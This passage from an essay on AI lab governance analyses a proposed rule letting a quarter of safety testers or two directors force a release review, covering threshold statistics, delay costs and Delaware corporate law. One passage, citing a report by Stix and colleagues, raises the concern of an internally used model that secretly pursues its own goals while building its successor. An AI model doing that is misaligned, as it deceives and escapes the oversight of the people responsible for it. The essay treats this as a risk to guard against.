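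On average, eight people object to a dangerous model and two to a safe one, so a useful threshold lies between two and eight. The chance that at least k people object is the sum of the following expression for every number j from k to 20:

C(20, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(20 − j)

Here p is each person's chance of objecting, and C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from 20. For a threshold of one, it is simpler to calculate the chance that nobody objects. With a safe model, that chance is 0.9^20, or 12%, so at least one of the 20 people objects in the other 88% of cases.

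| Objectors needed | Chance of review if the model is dangerous | Chance of review if it is safe | Dangerous releases reviewed, out of 5 | Needless reviews, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 88% | 5.0 | 83 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 32% | 5.0 | 31 |
| 5 | 95% | 4% | 4.7 | 4 |
| 7 | 75% | 0.2% | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 13% | Almost 0% | 0.6 | 0 |

If one person could force a review, the lab would delay nearly every release. If a majority of 11 had to agree, the lab would fail to review more than four of the five dangerous models, even though about eight people objected to each. With a threshold of five, the lab would hold about nine reviews per 100 releases, slightly more than half of them for dangerous models.

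A one-quarter threshold works less well in a small team. With eight people on the roll, two signatures would trigger a review of 89% of dangerous models but also of 19% of safe ones, or about 18 needless reviews. A lab with a small team might require three signatures.

### What shared errors, blocs and fear do to the result

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that testers object independently, because they often rely on the same results. Suppose half of the dangerous models have an obvious flaw, and each tester objects to these with a probability of 0.7. A misleading summary hides the flaw in the other half, so each tester objects to those with a probability of only 0.1. The average is still 0.4, but a threshold of five objections now catches 2.6 of the five dangerous models instead of 4.7.

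Shared errors can also cause false alarms. Suppose a faulty test makes one safe model in ten look alarming, so that each person has a 0.55 chance of objecting to that model and a 0.05 chance of objecting to each of the other safe models. The average chance of an objection stays at 0.1, but needless reviews rise from 4 to almost 10. Lowering the threshold to three would catch only 3.3 dangerous models and cause 16 needless reviews. Having some testers work from the raw data without seeing their colleagues' conclusions would help more.

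A fixed bloc of five people who object to everything would meet the threshold every time, so the lab would review all 100 releases, 95 of them needlessly. Raising the threshold to nine would mostly solve this, as the lab would catch 4.5 of the five dangerous models and do about five needless reviews. But without the bloc, the lab would catch only two of the five at that threshold.

The requirement to give well-founded reasons is a better defence. If the enforcement body rejected nine in ten of the bloc's demands about safe models and one in ten about dangerous ones, the lab would carry out nine or ten needless reviews and still examine 4.5 dangerous models. These rejection rates are guesses too, and an enforcement body without technical expertise might do much worse.

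Fear of signing could damage the rule at least as much as a bloc could. If only half of the people with doubts dared to sign, each person's chance of objecting to a dangerous model would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. With a threshold of five signatures, the rule would then catch an average of 1.9 of the five dangerous models. So keeping the names secret may matter more than whether the threshold is four or six.

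### When a delay is worth its cost

A forced review is worth holding if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the delay:

q × r × H > C

Here q is the share of reviews that concern a dangerous release, r is the chance that such a review prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of waiting. r is less than one because the investigator may miss the flaw or the board may not act on it.

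In the basic example, q is 0.54. Assume r is 0.5, the harm is $10 billion, and a 21-day delay costs the lab $500 million. That cost is about an eighth of what Anthropic earned in an average three weeks in the third quarter of 2026. It is only a fraction of those earnings because older models stay on sale. The expected benefit of a review is then 0.54 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $2.7 billion, more than five times the cost.

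If only one release in 1,000 is dangerous and everything else stays the same, the rule would trigger about one review of a dangerous model and 43 needless ones per 1,000 releases, so q falls to 0.02. The expected benefit is about $108 million, much less than the $500 million cost. The harm would have to exceed about $46 billion to justify the delay.

A higher threshold would help in this second case. If seven people had to sign, about 25% of the reviews would concern a dangerous model, and the expected benefit would rise to $1.2 billion. But the lab would miss 25% of dangerous models instead of 5%. A one-quarter threshold is therefore reasonable only if dangerous releases are fairly common or the possible harm is enormous.

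The lab bears most of the losses from waiting, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm from rushing, so a rule that is good for society can still look like a bad deal to the lab. But rushing can also hurt the lab. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value after the chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The lasting loss may have been much smaller, since share prices can recover quickly.

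### Why the rule belongs in the charter

A lab could adopt the rule as a company policy, but the people who adopted it could withdraw it as soon as five testers signed their first demand. To be binding, the rule has to be in a document that management and the board can't change on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs what such a document may contain.

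Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* allows a charter to define and limit the directors' powers in any way that doesn't conflict with state law.

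A charter clause may also depend on "a determination or action by any person or body" outside the document. Under the draft rule, the charter could therefore require the company to wait once the enforcement body had confirmed the signatures and the reasons. No director would have to vote for the delay.

In a 2004 decision reproduced by Justia, the court upheld a charter clause that restricted the directors' authority and said the law leaves wide room for such arrangements. That clause only set the date for determining which shareholders could vote by written consent. A clause that delays a product goes further, and a court might look at it more critically. The board's power to override should help, because the directors would still make the final decision.

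The draft keeps the usual simple majority of directors for an override. Delaware lets a charter require more, but on a board of seven, requiring six votes would let any two directors block the release permanently, which would turn their right to a review into a veto.

Changing a charter normally takes a proposal from the board and a vote of the stockholders. This would be weak protection at Anthropic, where the founders control 50.1% of the general vote, so the charter should also require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to remove the clause. At OpenAI, the foundation could have the same role.

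### Using a contract instead

A lab could also sign a contract with its trust or foundation promising to follow the rule. Such contracts used to be legally risky. In 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster, a judge on Delaware's business court, struck down an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a say over many board decisions. He held that it conflicted with the board's duty to manage the company.

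Delaware's legislature then changed the law. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* now lets a company agree by contract with its stockholders not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of a named person or body. The contract can't go beyond what a charter could lawfully contain.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision in January 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the founder's rights could lawfully have been in the charter, so putting them in a contract didn't make them automatically void. The pension fund waited nine years to challenge them, which was too long. The court didn't decide whether the agreement would have survived a prompt challenge.

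A contract has the advantage that the lab would need the other party's agreement to change it. But a court may award money for a breach instead of stopping the release, and a missing safety review would be hard to price. The contract should therefore state that a court may order the company to wait. A careful lab would use both the charter and a contract, since employees who aren't stockholders or parties to the contract might be unable to enforce either.

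### What a director can already find out

Even without the draft rule, directors in Delaware have "virtually unfettered" access to the company's books and records if their purpose is reasonably related to their position (Manwaring, 2016, *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*). A Delaware court reaffirmed this right in a case about the pizza company Papa John's (Troutman, 2019, *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights*).

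Courts seldom restrict a director's access to company records. JD Supra's *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services Inc* describes a 2016 ruling against a director who wanted to use the records to compete with the company or harm it, and calls the decision almost unprecedented. A director who wanted the records because they doubted a safeguard would have a much stronger claim to them.

But the right covers only books and records. That probably includes test logs and internal messages, but probably not what an engineer remembers or a new experiment on the model. Five testers may need that experiment. The draft rule therefore gives the investigator access to the model and requires employees to answer questions.

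Directors have their own legal reason to welcome an outside report. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. It also protects those who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so directors have little legal incentive to question a reassuring summary from management. A forced review would give the board a second account.

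The two directors who demand a review could still lose their seats, because stockholders can usually remove a director without giving a reason. But if one class of stock elected the director, only the holders of that class can do this. Directors elected by Anthropic's trust are therefore safer from the founders than directors the founders elect.

### Objections from the lab's side

Managers would probably object first that rivals will release their models while the lab waits. This is a real danger in a close race, but in the basic example the lab would hold only about nine reviews per 100 releases, so the average release would wait less than two days. If staff demanded a review on the day of the announcement, 14 of the 21 days would pass before the planned launch, so the launch would slip by a week.

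Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. An extra week would hardly have mattered then, but it matters more in 2026, when a lab may release several models in a few months. If a rival's lead would do serious damage, the board can end the wait by a recorded vote. If boards did this every time, the right would have little effect, and only a law that made all the labs wait could solve the problem.

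Managers might also fear that an outside investigator will leak secrets. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, suggests having outside experts sign confidentiality agreements and, if necessary, work at the lab in a secure room from which they can't take any information. The directors who read the investigator's report must already keep it confidential. As LexBlog explains, Chancellor Andre Bouchard of the Delaware court held that directors needn't sign an agreement to see company records, because they already have a duty of confidentiality as directors. Some risk remains, but a lab accepts a similar risk whenever it lets outsiders test its models.

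Staff might worry that management will hire people who never object. If five of the 20 people on the roll always stayed silent, a threshold of five would catch 78% of dangerous models instead of 95%. With ten, it would catch only 37%. Closing the roll before each release can't prevent this, because managers could change the team over several years.

Caputo points to a similar weakness at OpenAI in 2024. The chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend doing nothing if the Preparedness team reported a risk. His remedy of board-approved appointments and protection from dismissal would also suit a safety roll. Two directors could still act if the staff didn't.

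Even safety staff who weren't chosen for their obedience might stay quiet because of how they are paid. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that labs have limited the power of shareholders but not of "superstakeholders", such as employees and business partners with a large stake in future profits. A tester with valuable shares may lose money by delaying a launch. A lab could pay its safety staff more in cash and less in shares, though it might then lose some of them to rivals. The low threshold also helps, because a minority of the team can force a review even if the rest are worried about the share price.

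A lab might try to avoid the rule by splitting a major release into small updates, none of which looks worth reviewing. The enforcement body should therefore compare each update with the last version that went through the full process, and treat updates that rely on the same disputed safeguard as one release. Grouping them would also protect management, because if staff could challenge five safe updates separately, the chance of at least one needless review would rise from 4% to about 20%.

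The last way to avoid a review is to use a model only inside the company. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and some never to reach customers. They worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successor. The draft rule therefore counts internal use as a release.

Delaying internal use could slow the lab's research, including its safety research. Stix and colleagues propose different levels of access according to need, and the rule could do the same. During a review, a few named safety researchers could keep using the model under close monitoring while everyone else waited. The enforcement body would have to approve the list of names, because otherwise management could exempt much of the company.

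### Internal audit

Schuett wants labs to set up an internal audit team, which most listed companies in other industries have. The team would be independent of senior management and report to the board. A company's chief risk officer tells the directors how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that assessment. Auditors could check whether a lab skipped an important test or whether the people who built a model played down a bad result.

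Internal audit could find problems that no tester had noticed, which a right triggered by testers can't do. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could take their concerns to the auditors, who would pass them on to the board without any information leaving the company. But five testers couldn't make the auditors open a case, and a release wouldn't have to wait for the result.

He acknowledges that his proposal has limits, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors and few people know both auditing and AI. A lab could sensibly use auditors to check its procedures all year and an outside investigator to handle the disputes that staff bring.

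### An oversight board for internal use

Stix and colleagues propose a board that would decide whether a lab may use a new model internally. A team of employees would test the model and write a report. The board would read it, consult outside experts if necessary, and set rules on who may use the model and for what. Its members could be independent experts or, for models that affect national security, government officials.

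This board would have more power than the draft rule gives anyone, because it could refuse permission. It would also examine every advanced model, whether or not anybody had complained. But it would depend on a report written by employees, so a tester who disagreed with the report would need a way to reach the board. Stix and colleagues include a channel for such concerns, but they don't say the board must investigate them.

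They also acknowledge that an outside board may fail if others can dissolve or overrule it, and cite what happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023. A minority right would have the same weakness if it were only a policy. If a lab created such a board, the board could enforce the draft rule, as long as management couldn't replace its members.

### A chamber elected by the staff

Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, goes much further. She wants companies to have two chambers, one for people who invest money and one for people who invest labour. Together they would choose the top managers, and either could veto the main strategic decisions. She argues that AI changes too quickly for outsiders to regulate well, and that employees know about its dangers long before regulators do.

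Her argument about knowledge also supports the draft rule. But her staff chamber would represent all the employees, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported Sam Altman in 2023. Many also own shares, so the chamber might well side with the investors on a profitable release. Five worried testers would be a small minority there, as they are in the company.

Ferreras has a broader aim than safety reviews. She thinks people should have a say in how their workplace is run. That may be a good reason for a staff chamber, but it doesn't remove the need for a minority right. Her chamber could let a quarter of its members demand a review even when the rest wanted to launch.

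### A public regulator

A public regulator could make every lab wait under the same conditions, which none of the company-level proposals can do. It could also represent the people who would suffer the harm, and its decisions would have the force of law. Caputo and Schuett both conclude that labs will need outside regulation even if they improve their own structures. Schuett's reason is that developers shouldn't "grade their own homework".

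Ferreras fears that regulators will either suppress useful inventions or fall under the influence of the companies they regulate, because the companies know so much more. A minority right could reduce this gap in knowledge, because a demand signed by a quarter of a lab's safety team would show the regulator where to look.

Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring every large lab to adopt a minority right and letting the regulator appoint the enforcement body. The lab would pay for the review, its board would still make the decision, and the regulator would receive a copy of the report. Management couldn't repeal such a rule, and a careful lab would no longer lose time to a rival without one.
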